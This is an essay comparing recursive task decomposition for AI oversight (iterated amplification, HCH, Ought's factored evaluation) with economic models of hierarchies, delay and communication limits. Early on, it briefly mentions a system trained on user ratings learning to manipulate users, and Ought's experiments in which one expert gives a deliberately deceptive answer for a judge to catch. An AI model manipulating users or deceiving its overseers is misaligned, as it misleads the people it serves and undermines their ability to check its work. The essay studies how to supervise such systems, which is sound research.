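# The Limits of Recursive Task Decomposition: Evidence from the Economics of Hierarchies

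## How recursive task decomposition works and why it resembles an organisation

Recursive task decomposition answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving each to a separate worker, and combining the answers. A worker whose question is still too hard splits it again, so the work forms a tree, with the original question at the top and questions small enough to answer directly at the bottom. The workers may be people or AI models. AI safety researchers call the approach factored cognition. Its subtasks are self-contained, and the worker doing one need not know the whole task. Each worker is a node of the tree, and whatever the worker can see of the wider task is the node's context. Economists have studied a similar process since the 1950s, in models of firms whose members share a goal but have little time to read, think and talk.

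### The supervision problem

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. A program can supply this signal for the game of Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for photograph labelling by looking at the photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough of what a machine is doing to judge it. Developers could in principle wait for results, but the results of a transit design take something like ten years to come in. In practice, developers often train on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with the real aim, such as user satisfaction ratings. A system trained hard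 enough on those ratings may learn to manipulate users.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a method that assumes a person can identify the smaller parts of any piece of a task they are given, and can do very small instances of the task themselves. Defending a network, for example, splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. After enough splits, someone only has to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interactions is awkward because whoever answers it needs to know something about both the server attacks and the router attacks.

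### Amplification and distillation

Amplification makes a worker more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to assistants. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a human expert H works with a model X, and the pair is called Amplify^H(X). H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion Q₁, which X answers. H reads the answer, poses Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of rounds before writing a final answer. The pair is slower than X alone, but X can learn from its answers if they are even slightly better than X's own.

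Distillation is that learning step: training one model to give directly the answers that the amplified system gives. Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, alternates the two, so that each round starts from a stronger model. The 2018 implementation ran four processes side by side:

1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
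3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions than H would have time for.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X. X learns to copy these answers too, and the range of questions it can answer widens.

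In one of the paper's toy tasks, a model must work out where item x ends up after k repeats of a fixed shuffle of 64 items, σ. This position is written σᵏ(x). The rule for splitting the question is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). To find where x lands after 32 shuffles, the model finds where it lands after 16, then where an item in that place lands after 16 more. Applying the rule all the way down leads to 32 look-ups, but a model that has already learned to answer for 16 shuffles needs only two calls. On five tasks of this kind, the method learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. But the decomposer was a hand-written algorithm in every case, and the authors say the experiments do not show whether people can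 split interesting real-world tasks.

Distillation matters because a tree's size grows quickly with its depth, the number of levels it has. A tree with L levels and a span of s subordinates per node has 1 + s + s² + … + sᴸ⁻¹ nodes. A span of ten gives 1,111 nodes at four levels and over a million at seven. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk from a non-profit that studied such trees with human participants, explains how IDA avoids building large trees. Each round trains a single fast model to stand in for a small tree, and the next round builds another small tree from copies of that model. If every distillation is faithful, n rounds give roughly the answers of a tree with n + 1 levels, using only the compute needed to run one model.

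The model is trained on the tree's answers but not on the decomposition that produced them, so it may reach the same answers by a quite different route. A limit on what trees can answer therefore applies to the source of the training answers, and not necessarily to the trained model.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, lists further conditions that the scheme must meet. Neither distillation nor amplification may introduce aims that the human overseer does not share, and at least some people must be able to keep amplifying themselves to arbitrarily high ability, given enough assistants, memory and time. The theory of what trees can and cannot do is relevant mostly to the condition about ability.

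Christiano calls the unlimited version of the tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, without end. Nobody could run HCH, but *Epistemology of HCH* describes its main use as an ideal for what a question-answerer aligned with a given person should be like, one that practical schemes such as IDA try to approach. A reader commenting on the post by paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*, pointed out that the definition is circular and that more than one machine might satisfy it. If Hugh always repeated the machine's answer to the same question, any answer would be consistent with the definition. A tree with a finite number of levels avoids this problem because the nodes at the bottom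 have to answer without consulting another copy.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that workers can solve complex cognitive tasks by recursively breaking them into small, self-contained subtasks. Ought split it into two questions. The first is whether a tree of short pieces of work can match one person working over a long time, for essentially all important tasks. The second is whether, if so, a large enough tree beats every other systematic way of solving problems. A yes to the first would not settle the second, since trees might match a good analyst and then stop improving however many nodes they had.

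Most of the difficulty is in making subtasks self-contained, so that a node can do each one without knowing what the larger task is. In a progress report, Ought (2018) described "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people ignorant of the big picture could supervise. In the set-up from the talk, each person gets a question, a scratchpad, a budget to divide among subquestions, and perhaps 15 minutes. The person knows nothing about the rest of the tree except what is in the question and the answers to subquestions, and nobody carries unrecorded understanding from one step to another. This is attractive for safety because every step of the reasoning is available to inspect and a person has endorsed each one.

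Making subtasks self-contained also takes a lot of work. Members of an ordinary team know what project they are on, which helps them interpret ambiguous instructions and notice when a question has missed the point. In a tree of self-contained subtasks, the asker has to anticipate what the answerer will need and write it down. Ought chose its test problems with this in mind, such as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a normal reader would approach with habits formed on all the earlier exercises, or a puzzle whose answer comes to people in the shower the next morning. According to the talk, the framework can run any algorithm. It fails when short pieces of work are not enough to come up with the right one.

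What a tree can do depends heavily on how much its nodes can pass to their neighbours. In the simplest trees, nodes exchange only short questions and short answers. A node cannot ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car, because the novel does not fit in the question. Pointers solve this by letting a node refer to a stored text, which it can open in part or pass on unread. A node can then order another to "apply this instruction to every item on this list" without knowing the instruction or the items. Christiano and colleagues relied on something similar for questions about long texts, such as a hundred-page design document. H looks at small parts as needed, and they hoped that subquestions would depend on less and less of the text until they concerned isolated facts. Pointers let the tree as a whole reach more text, but they do not increase how much any one node can read.

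Designers can also let nodes write at length or ask each other for clarification. Ought thought short messages made the work easier to automate and removed one class of security weakness, but guessed that the right amount of communication was somewhat more than its own examples allowed. The HCH literature makes a similar distinction between weak HCH, which is Christiano's original definition, and strong HCH, a later extension. A limit proved for trees that pass only short questions and answers may not hold for trees with pointers and conversation.

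### Checking an answer instead of producing it

A tree can also check an answer or argument that came from somewhere else. This is called factored evaluation, and it splits the checking among nodes with little context. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) uses a grammar exercise to show how this differs from producing an answer. A node producing an answer gets the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and has to return a list. A node doing evaluation decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question.

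In March 2019 Ought switched its experiments from producing answers to evaluating them, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Where an expert or a trained model can already answer well, there is also little point in reproducing that skill by splitting the work into small tasks. The staff had found, too, that producing answers to any interesting question took extremely large trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, two experts read a whole music review and gave competing answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between them. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question went to a different judge, who again had to pick the honest answer.

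Ought (2020) later used a stricter form. An expert makes a claim about a film review, supports it with subclaims, and supports each subclaim with quotations from the review. One judge sees only the main claim and the subclaims, and estimates how likely the claim is if the subclaims are all true. Another sees a single subclaim with its quotations. The procedure accepts the main claim only if every step passes. In debate, by contrast, a proposal by Irving and colleagues in which AI systems argue opposite sides, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before deciding.

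### The same problem in a firm

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the human overseer to a chief executive, who gets far more done by delegating than by working alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be suited to parallel work, and the collaboration only has to help a little. Most importantly, each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, so there is no need to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences".

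Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, sort the obstacles facing an organisation into two groups. One comes from members who want different things. The other remains even when they all want the same thing, because the talking, writing, reading and thinking needed to exchange information and make joint decisions take time and energy. In a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom that they review, a manager of ability α who spends time τ studying a unit of the firm learns that unit's true cost figure plus an error of ε/(ατ), where ε is random noise, so halving the time doubles the error. More managers are useful because they bring more hours to the decision, but the best number of managers first rises with their ability and then falls, since a few very able ones can find nearly all the savings. Other models in the same tradition treat managers as processors arranged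 in a hierarchy and study its delay, the time from the arrival of information to the answer at the top.

The general framework behind much of this work is team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop in the 1950s. It is the theory of groups whose members share one goal but hold different information. Let x be the state of the world, which no member sees in full. Member i receives a signal yᵢ = ηᵢ(x) and follows a decision rule δᵢ that turns the signal into an action, aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ). The payoff is

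ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

a function of the state and of everyone's actions, and it is the same function for every member. An economist fixes who learns what (the functions ηᵢ), works out the decision rules that give the highest expected payoff, and then compares that figure across different arrangements of information, less whatever each arrangement costs. Extensions of the model let one member pass a message to another, who combines it with a signal of their own.

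Because the members share a goal, two results hold that would fail if their interests conflicted. First, giving a member more accurate information can never lower the best achievable payoff, because that member could always go on acting as before. Second, if the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions, a set of decision rules that no single member can improve alone is the best possible set. Garicano and Prat regard the theory's main weakness as its failure to account for the resources needed to acquire and process information. A node that can read only a few pages uses up some of that capacity with each extra page, and the models of limited managers exist largely to account for this constraint.

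Team theory assumes that all members of an organisation share a goal. This is an optimistic assumption for most real firms, but it is close to what the designers intend for copies of one cooperative worker, which is why the theory is relevant to them. Failures in team-theory models occur even though every member is trying to help, so better intentions cannot fix them. If the copies pursued their own aims, incentive problems would add to these failures. How far evidence from real bureaucracies applies to AI is disputed.

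A small example makes the comparison concrete. An archive holds 1,000 documents, each recording one debt and its amount along with some prose about the people and events behind it. Someone wants to know four things:

- the total owed;
- the largest single debt;
- the median debt, the one in the middle when they stand in order of size;
- whether any of the documents contradict each other.

Suppose a node can read at most ten documents, or ten short messages from nodes below it. One obvious tree then has a hundred readers at the bottom, ten nodes above them and one at the top, for 111 nodes in three levels. In team-theory terms, the state x is the content of the whole archive, a node's signal is the ten items it reads, and its action is the message it sends up. The payoff is 1 if the answer at the top is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus a penalty for any delay, and all 111 nodes share the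 objective of maximising it.

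## How fast a hierarchy can process information

The payoff in the archive example includes a penalty for delay, so the time the 111 nodes take matters. Suppose that reading one document or message takes one unit of time. Each of the three levels then needs 10 units, and the levels work one after another, so the total owed is ready after 30 units. One person reading alone would need 1,000. A differently shaped tree with only 100 nodes could find the total in 17 units if some nodes were allowed to read more than ten items.

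The figure of 17 comes from a model by the economist Roy Radner. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner evaluated a network of managers by its delay and the number of managers in it.

### The minimum delay

In the basic version of the model, N items arrive at the same moment and P managers must reduce them to one answer, such as their sum or the largest item. Cukrowski (1995) sets out the rules in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*. Each manager has an in-tray of unlimited size and a register that holds one running result. Taking one item from the tray and adding it to the register takes one unit of time, even when the register is empty. Sending a result to another manager takes no time, but the recipient needs one unit to read it, just as for a raw item. Managers make no mistakes. A network is efficient if no other network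 achieves the same delay with fewer managers, or a shorter delay with the same number.

The minimum delay is

D(N, P) = ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and N mod P is the remainder when N is divided by P. If the items divide evenly and P is a power of two, this reduces to N/P + log₂P. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how to build the tree for that case. Every manager first works through N/P items. The managers then pair off, and one member of each pair reads the other's result, which halves the number still working. The remaining managers pair off again, and so on until one is left. With 40 items and eight managers, the first stage takes 5 units and leaves eight partial sums. These become four, then two, then one in 3 more units, for a delay of 8.

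No arrangement can be faster, which can be shown by counting the pieces that still have to be combined, whether raw items or partial results. A manager's first operation only loads an item into an empty register, and each later operation merges two pieces into one. So after ⌊N/P⌋ units of time, at least P + (N mod P) pieces remain, which is one partial result for each manager plus any items left over when N is divided by P. After that, the number of pieces can at best halve in each unit, because every merge needs two of them. Reducing them to one therefore takes at least as many further units as the logarithm in the formula.

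For the archive's 1,000 items, the formula gives these delays:

| Managers | Units spent on raw items | Further units to combine results | Delay | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 1,009 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 1,099 |
| 500 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1,499 |

The total working time is N + P − 1, because every manager except the top one produces a report that someone has to read. The first nine extra managers save 896 units of delay. Going from 100 managers to 500 saves only 6, and the last twelve save nothing, because 488 managers would also finish in 11 units. Even 1,000 managers would take 11 units, because the delay cannot fall below 1 + ⌈log₂N⌉ however many managers there are.

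Adding workers cannot overcome this limit, but it is mild. Multiplying the archive by a thousand, to a million documents, raises the minimum delay only from 11 units to 21. If a tree has enough nodes and its task really has this structure, having more material does little to slow the answer.

In Radner's model, managers all work at the same speed, however many there are, but an organisation with a fixed budget may have to give each manager fewer resources as it adds more of them. A second paper by Cukrowski, *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (1995), examines this problem by letting an office's speed depend on its staff and equipment. Dividing one office into two gives each new office half the items and half the resources, and adds one operation to combine their results. With N items, the division shortens the delay only if each new office works at more than 1/2 + 1/N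 of the original speed, or 50.1% for 1,000 items. If half the resources give exactly half the speed, the division slightly lengthens the delay.

The same arithmetic applies to a fixed computing budget. If one AI worker could use the whole budget as efficiently as several workers, splitting it would not produce the answer any sooner. A tree is faster when a single worker gets diminishing returns from more computing power, for instance because it must do its steps in order.

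### Why the fastest trees are irregular

The fastest tree is less regular than a normal organisation chart because managers of different ranks report directly to the same person, which economists call skip-level reporting. In the eight-manager example, the top manager reads five raw items, as everyone else does, and then takes reports from three people. One of them supervises nobody, one supervises a single person and one supervises two. In a regular hierarchy, where each manager supervises only the level immediately below, everyone above the bottom sits idle until the first reports arrive. In the irregular tree, managers spend that time processing raw data.

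Schulte and Grüner compared this tree with two regular ones. Their formulas give the following results for 56 items:

- The irregular tree, with eight managers, takes 7 + 3 = 10 units.
- A flat tree, with one manager above seven others, takes 8 + 7 = 15 units, since the top manager must read seven reports in a row.
- A steep tree of seven managers, in which everyone above the bottom level has exactly two subordinates, takes 14 + 4 = 18 units.

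Schulte and Grüner also modeled managers who try to choose the best of N alternatives through pairwise comparisons, each of which goes wrong with a fixed probability. They proved that the irregular tree, which is the fastest, is also more likely than either regular tree to choose the best alternative and less likely to choose the worst. With 56 alternatives and a 10% chance of error in each comparison, it picks the best one about 49% of the time, against 44% for the flat tree and 40% for the steep one. A single manager comparing all 56 in sequence would succeed about 16% of the time. These rates differ because the best alternative has to survive every comparison it enters, and it faces at most nine in the irregular tree, 13 in the flat tree, 15 in the steep tree and 55 with a single manager.

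The result assumes that managers are equally able and want the same thing. If they disagree about what makes an alternative good, if errors matter, and if the alternatives differ, then the efficient network depends on the problem, according to Cukrowski. This may partly explain why real firms look more regular than the model implies. Cukrowski quotes Radner's remark that AT&T had the term "skip-level reporting" but that the practice did not seem to be widespread.

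### When new data keep arriving

Another reason for regular hierarchies is that most organisations never finish their work. A sales department gets new figures every week, and a network that produces one answer quickly may not be ready for the next batch. Throughput, the rate at which a network can complete batches, then matters alongside delay. Garicano and Prat illustrate the difference with batches of just four items:

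| Arrangement | Delay | Total working time per batch | Time before the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads all four items | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers read two each, then one reads the other's result | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two managers read two each, and a third reads both results | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Each arrangement is best on one measure. A lone manager uses the least working time. Radner's two-manager tree has the shortest delay, but its top manager is busy for 3 units per batch. The three-manager network has no shorter delay than a lone manager and uses 50% more working time, but nobody in it is busy for more than 2 units per batch, so it completes twice as many batches as one person would in the same time.

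Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) derived trees like the three-manager one in *The Firm as a Communication Network*. They also gave a different reason for having several people. Agents take time to absorb information that others send them, and they can cut this time by specialising in particular types of information. Collaboration is worthwhile when specialising saves more time than the extra communication takes. Efficient networks in their model are centralised, and people delegate to subordinates only when overloaded. Each item also tends to pass through the same number of people on its way to the top, which makes the tree more regular than Radner's.

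Part of this regularity comes from requiring the same network to handle each batch. In a short overview of the field, *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) reported that without this requirement the efficient networks are not hierarchies, because different groups of managers come together for different batches. Human organisations have good reasons to avoid constant reshuffling, since people need to know whom they report to. Software can reassign identical copies of an AI model much more easily. It is less clear what such copies would gain by specialising, except where one has already read the relevant material or has instructions suited to it.

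### Deciding while the world changes

Radner's model assumes that delay is harmful. Later models derived the harm from the fact that circumstances change while managers process information, so every decision rests on somewhat outdated data. A larger sample gives a more accurate picture of conditions when it was collected, but it takes longer to process, so the data are more outdated by the time managers use them.

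Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, worked out this trade-off for a firm that has to estimate one changing quantity, such as the state of its market. The quantity drifts at random, with variance σᵥ² per period, and each observation of it contains an error with variance σₑ². In the simplest version, managers cost nothing, communication takes no time, and the firm averages a new sample of n observations every period without using the earlier ones. Its expected squared error is

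σₑ²/n + ⌈log₂n⌉σᵥ².

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the drift that occurs while the firm adds up n numbers. Suppose σₑ² is 1. When σᵥ² is 0.01, the best sample is 64 observations, with an expected squared error of about 0.076. When σᵥ² is 0.1, the best sample falls to eight observations and the error rises to 0.425. When σᵥ² is 1, the firm does best to rely on a single observation. Even if staff cost nothing, a firm in a fast-changing market should employ few people, because the results of processing more data would arrive too late to help.

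If the firm has to pay its managers, a small staff is also best when the market barely changes, since a few people can keep up with it. Meagher and colleagues found, mostly by numerical tests, that the optimal staff is largest at intermediate rates of change, when the market changes fast enough to justify processing a lot of data each period but slowly enough for the results to still be useful.

A hierarchy can also respond to change by letting different levels make different decisions. In one of the models that Van Zandt reviewed, a head office divides a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. If it deals with the shops directly, its decisions use data that are 4 + log₂n periods old, or 14 periods for 1,024 shops. If the firm instead creates 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the head office divides the resource among the divisions, and each division office divides its share among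 its shops. A division office has fewer numbers to add up, so its data are 9 periods old. The head office has to wait for the divisions' figures, so its data are 18 periods old. The extra level also raises the number of calculations per period from 3,073 to 3,201.

In a deeper hierarchy, the head office therefore decides using older data, while lower offices use fresher data. Whether adding levels helps depends on how much of the important work the lower offices can do on their own. They can shift resources between shops within a division, but only the head office can move resources between divisions.

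Economists had long wondered whether such problems limit the size of firms. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that hiring more managers cannot help, because coordination means comparing each decision with all the others and so has to pass through "a single brain". In the models of Radner and his successors, the difficulty is delay. Combining everyone's information takes longer as the organisation grows, even when many people share the work and the person at the top is not overloaded.

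Whether this actually limits size depends on what else is fixed. Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, gave the value of an office's decisions as

σ²(s − 1)bᴸ,

where σ² measures the overall volatility of the shops' circumstances, s is the number of direct subordinates, and L is the age of the office's information. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the information's value that survives each period, so a low b means rapid change. If b is 0.9, information that is 10 periods old keeps about 35% of its value, and information that is 30 periods old keeps about 4%. For the office at the top, L grows both with the number of levels and with the logarithm of the number of shops.

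If the number of levels is fixed, a hierarchy has a largest worthwhile size even when managers cost nothing, because growth gives at least some offices more subordinates and slows them down. If managers cost nothing and the hierarchy can add levels freely, there is no such limit. Two hierarchies can always gain by putting a new office above them, because its decisions are worth a little however old its data are, and the existing offices can carry on much as before. If managers must be paid, there is a limit again, because the value of the top office's decisions shrinks towards zero as the organisation grows, while the office's wage bill does not. At some point the firm would do better as two independent ones. The model leaves out coordination between independent firms through markets, so it probably overstates how large firms should be.

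Rapid change lowers b, which most harms the offices with the oldest information. Optimal hierarchies therefore become smaller and leave more decisions to lower levels. Faster managers use fresher information, so larger and more centralised organisations become worthwhile. For a tree of AI workers, the best size and degree of centralisation depend on how fast the nodes work compared with how fast the thing they monitor changes. If the nodes read a hundred times faster than people, they could justify more central control over the same network or market than a human staff could.

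Reading reports can also leave a manager less time for newer information. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, give the example of a manager choosing between today's newspaper and a subordinate's summary of the previous five days' news. When things are changing very quickly, the newspaper may be the better use of time. They constructed a case in which a fresh observation is always worth more than a subordinate's report, so one person should make each decision alone even if assistants cost nothing. This cannot happen when all the data arrive together, as in Radner's original model, because there are no newer data for the report to displace. They also found that delay need not make large organisations inefficient, because such organisations can combine old data with new instead of waiting for complete information. In their model,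 larger size could raise or lower efficiency, depending on the statistical assumptions.

### What carries over to trees of AI workers

Herbert Simon, whom Garicano and Prat quote, distinguished decisions with deadlines from those whose timing is flexible, and thought the two called for rather different systems. Questions for AI trees divide in the same way. The archive's contents do not change while the nodes read, so an answer after 30 units is as good as one after 17 unless somebody needs it sooner. But when a tree is defending a computer network, new log entries keep coming in, and a perfect summary of yesterday's attack may be useless against today's. Distillation helps with deadlines by moving much of the tree's delay into training, but a model that learned from old answers still needs current data if the facts have changed.

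The delay formula also requires the operation to be associative, meaning that (A ∗ B) ∗ C always equals A ∗ (B ∗ C). Workers can then group their results in any way and still get the right answer. Addition and taking the larger of two numbers are both associative, so the formula covers the archive's total and its largest debt. It does not cover the median or the search for contradictions, for which a short report from each group of documents is generally not enough.

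Even for a suitable operation, Radner's managers have a different kind of capacity limit from AI nodes. A manager can process only one item per unit of time, but there is no limit on how many it can process over time, because it keeps a running total and forgets the rest. In the 100-node tree that finishes in 17 units, the top node reads ten documents and then seven reports. A node whose fixed text limit leaves room for only ten items could not do this if it had to keep everything it read, but it could if it were able to discard each document after adding the debt to its total. The model also assumes that any message takes one unit of time to process, whatever its length, which is reasonable for single numbers but not for reports in prose.

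The biggest difference is that Radner's managers have their items from the start and can all begin at once, while the lower nodes in a tree that decomposes questions must wait for the upper ones to write the subquestions. Often the second subquestion also depends on the answer to the first, as it can in amplification. The shortest possible delay is then the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. In the worst case, every subquestion depends on the answer before it, so all 1,111 nodes of a four-level tree with a span of ten would work in turn, and the tree would be no faster than a single worker. Real teams of language-model agents have further delays that the formula leaves out, so their speed has to be measured.

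The 32 look-ups in the shuffling task of Christiano and colleagues form a chain of this kind, because a worker must know where the item is now to look up where it goes next. Adding workers doesn't help if each answer gives the position of only one item. But if each answer lists where all 64 items go, workers can apply the single shuffle twice to get the list for two shuffles, apply that list twice to get the list for four, and reach 32 after five doublings. With 64 workers, each responsible for one entry, every doubling takes one round of look-ups. The critical path falls from 32 steps to five because the messages are 64 times longer.

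## What is lost when a task is split

The workers in the shuffling task saved time by sending longer messages, but a node with a fixed reading limit, like those in the archive example, often can't use them. A tree of such nodes gives an exact answer only if every node can reduce what it has read to a compact summary, which is a short message that holds everything the next level needs.

### Totals, averages and medians

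The total owed and the largest debt can each be found by having every node pass up a single number, either the sum of the debts below it or the largest of them. *Data Cube*, a paper on database queries by Gray and colleagues, calls functions that combine this way distributive.

Averages need slightly more care, because averaging the averages from different branches can give the wrong answer. If ten debts average $100 and two others average $400, the average of all twelve is $150, but the average of the two averages is $250. Nodes can avoid this mistake by sending just a sum and a count, however many documents their branches cover, and leaving the division to the top node.

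No message of fixed size is enough for an exact median. Suppose three nodes hold the debts {1, 2, 30}, {3, 4, 40} and {20, 21, 50}. The median of all nine is 20, but the median of the three medians is 4. Longer reports work only if they grow with the data. Take a branch that covers 100 of the archive's 1,000 documents, and count the 500th smallest debt as the median. If 499 debts elsewhere are smaller than all of the branch's and the rest are larger, the median is the branch's smallest debt. If only 400 are smaller, it is the branch's largest. Each number in between makes a different one of the branch's debts the median. Which case holds depends on documents outside the branch, so its nodes would have to pass on all 100 figures.

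The top node can still find the median by using several rounds. In each round, it guesses an amount and requests a count of the debts no larger than that amount. Counts can be added up as easily as totals. If the count is at least 500, the median is no larger than the guess. Otherwise, the median is larger. For whole-dollar debts of up to a million dollars, 20 guesses are always enough, since each one halves the range. Each round takes 30 units of time, so finding the median takes 600 units, compared with 30 for the total.

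*Selection from read-only memory with limited workspace* (2014) describes a faster method devised by Munro and Paterson. Each pass over the data samples the values still in contention and uses the sample to narrow the range, until the remaining candidates fit in memory. With N values and room for s of them, the number of passes grows in proportion to log N / log s. According to *Finding the Median (Obliviously) with Bounded Space* (2015), Munro and Paterson also showed that the number of passes must grow at least this fast. Small nodes therefore must reread the data, though increasing the number of items from a thousand to a million only about doubles the number of passes.

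### Contradictions depend on pairs

Whether two documents contradict each other depends on both of them, and a reader who sees only one may have no reason to mention the detail that conflicts with the other. Suppose the nodes are ten times as capable as before, so that ten of them can cover the archive's 1,000 documents by reading 100 each. Each node sees 4,950 pairs of documents, so all ten together see 49,500 of the archive's 499,500 pairs. No node sees both documents in the other 90% of pairs.

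Extra nodes can close this gap. If the archive is divided into 20 groups of 50 documents and each of the 190 possible pairs of groups goes to a different node, each node reads 100 documents and, for any two documents, at least one node reads both. The nodes can all work at once, and each reports only the contradictions it finds, so the answer need not take much longer. But together they read 19,000 documents, counting repeats, compared with 1,000 for ten nodes.

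Any scheme needs at least 110 nodes. Each document has to share a node with each of the 999 others, and it can share any one node with at most 99, so it must go to at least 11 nodes. In *Some Pairs Problems*, Ullman and Ullman (2016) give the general rule that the average number of copies of each item must be at least the number of items divided by the capacity of a node. If nodes can read only ten documents, as in the original example, each document must go to at least 111 nodes, and the archive needs at least 11,100.

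Large comparisons of this kind do occur. *Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (2015) gives the example of a search for drug interactions using patient records for 6,500 drugs, or about 21 million pairs of drugs.

The nodes have less to read if only some pairs matter. Suppose an index shows that only 2,000 pairs of documents mention the same person. With one node per pair, the nodes would read 4,000 documents in total, about a fifth as many as in a full comparison. Ullman and Ullman proved that, for some problems, no method does much better than whichever of these two approaches requires less reading. Other problems have a structure that reduces the reading further, for instance if all the documents about one family fit into one node. But whoever builds the index has to know in advance what a contradiction will look like. A report that a flood closed the only road on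 Tuesday may contradict a receipt for goods delivered on Tuesday, though the two documents have no name in common.

Costs rise much faster when more than two documents are involved. One document might record that Anna's debt is older than Ben's, another that Ben's is older than Clara's, and another that Clara's is older than Anna's. Any two of these are consistent, but all three can't be true. Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation*, worked out how to calculate the minimum cost in such cases. If there are I items and O combinations to check, and a worker holding q items can check at most g(q) combinations, the average number of workers that receive each item is at least

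q × O / (g(q) × I),

provided that g(q)/q increases with q. For pairs in the archive this comes to 999/99, or just over ten, and for sets of three it comes to about 103. In terms of nodes that read 100 documents, checking every set of three takes at least 1,028, every set of four takes over 10,000, and every set of ten takes about 15 billion.

At that point the computation is impractical, and if a contradiction appears only when more than 100 documents are read together, no number of nodes can find it by direct reading. But the total owed is easy to compute, even though it depends on all 1,000 documents. The number of items involved is therefore a problem only when the combinations matter and nodes have no short summary of part of a combination. If each document about Anna, Ben and Clara can be reduced to a line recording whose debt is older, a single node may be able to read all the lines.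 Afrati and colleagues found a similar saving in multiplying large tables of numbers. Working in two rounds, with partial results in between, never required more communication than the best one-round method and often required much less.

### Why asking again helps

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to information as it passes along a chain. Let X be something a person wants to know, Y some evidence about it, and Z a report that someone writes from Y alone. Then

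I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is whether a signature is forged, Y is the letter that bears it, and Z is a one-line summary of the letter, no amount of thought about Z can yield more information about the forgery than the letter contained. If the summary leaves out everything about the signature, the parent node cannot recover it from the summary.

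Some summaries lose nothing useful. The sum of ten debts leaves out almost everything in the ten documents that record them, but nothing relevant to the total.

The inequality also does not prevent a parent from learning more by asking again. A second answer comes from the original letter, so the chain no longer runs through the summary alone. The inequality then applies to all the messages together, which could in principle convey everything in the letter. But the parent needs a reason to ask. It will ask about the signature if another branch has reported a forger at work in the same town, but otherwise it may never ask.

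Further questions can save a great deal of communication, as an example in Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), shows. Alice has a list of people who all know each other, and Bob has a list of people none of whom know each other. Both have a chart of who knows whom, and they want to find out whether anyone is on both lists. Alice names someone on her list who knows fewer than half the people on the chart. If that person isn't on Bob's list, they cross off everyone that person doesn't know, since everyone on Alice's list knows everyone else on it. If Alice has nobody to name, Bob names someone on his list who knows at least half the people, and they cross off everyone that person knows. If neither can name anyone, the lists do not overlap. Each round at least halves the number of people left, so about 200 bits of conversation are enough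 for 1,000 people. A single message from Alice to Bob could not save a comparable amount.

For other questions, conversation doesn't help. Suppose one node has a list of which of 1,000 debts have been repaid, another has a list of which are still outstanding, and a contradiction is any debt on both lists. An exact method for detecting contradictions needs at least 1,000 bits in the worst case, about as many as sending a whole list. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases in which the second list contains exactly the debts missing from the first, one for each possible first list, and none contains a contradiction. If two of these cases led to the same conversation, swapping their second lists would leave the conversation unchanged, because each node's messages depend only on its own list and the messages it has received. But at least one of the swapped cases contains a contradiction, which the nodes would miss.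 So every case needs its own conversation, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different conversations require at least 1,000 bits. That is trivial for a computer, but it grows in proportion to the number of debts, whereas a total only gains a digit when the sum grows tenfold.

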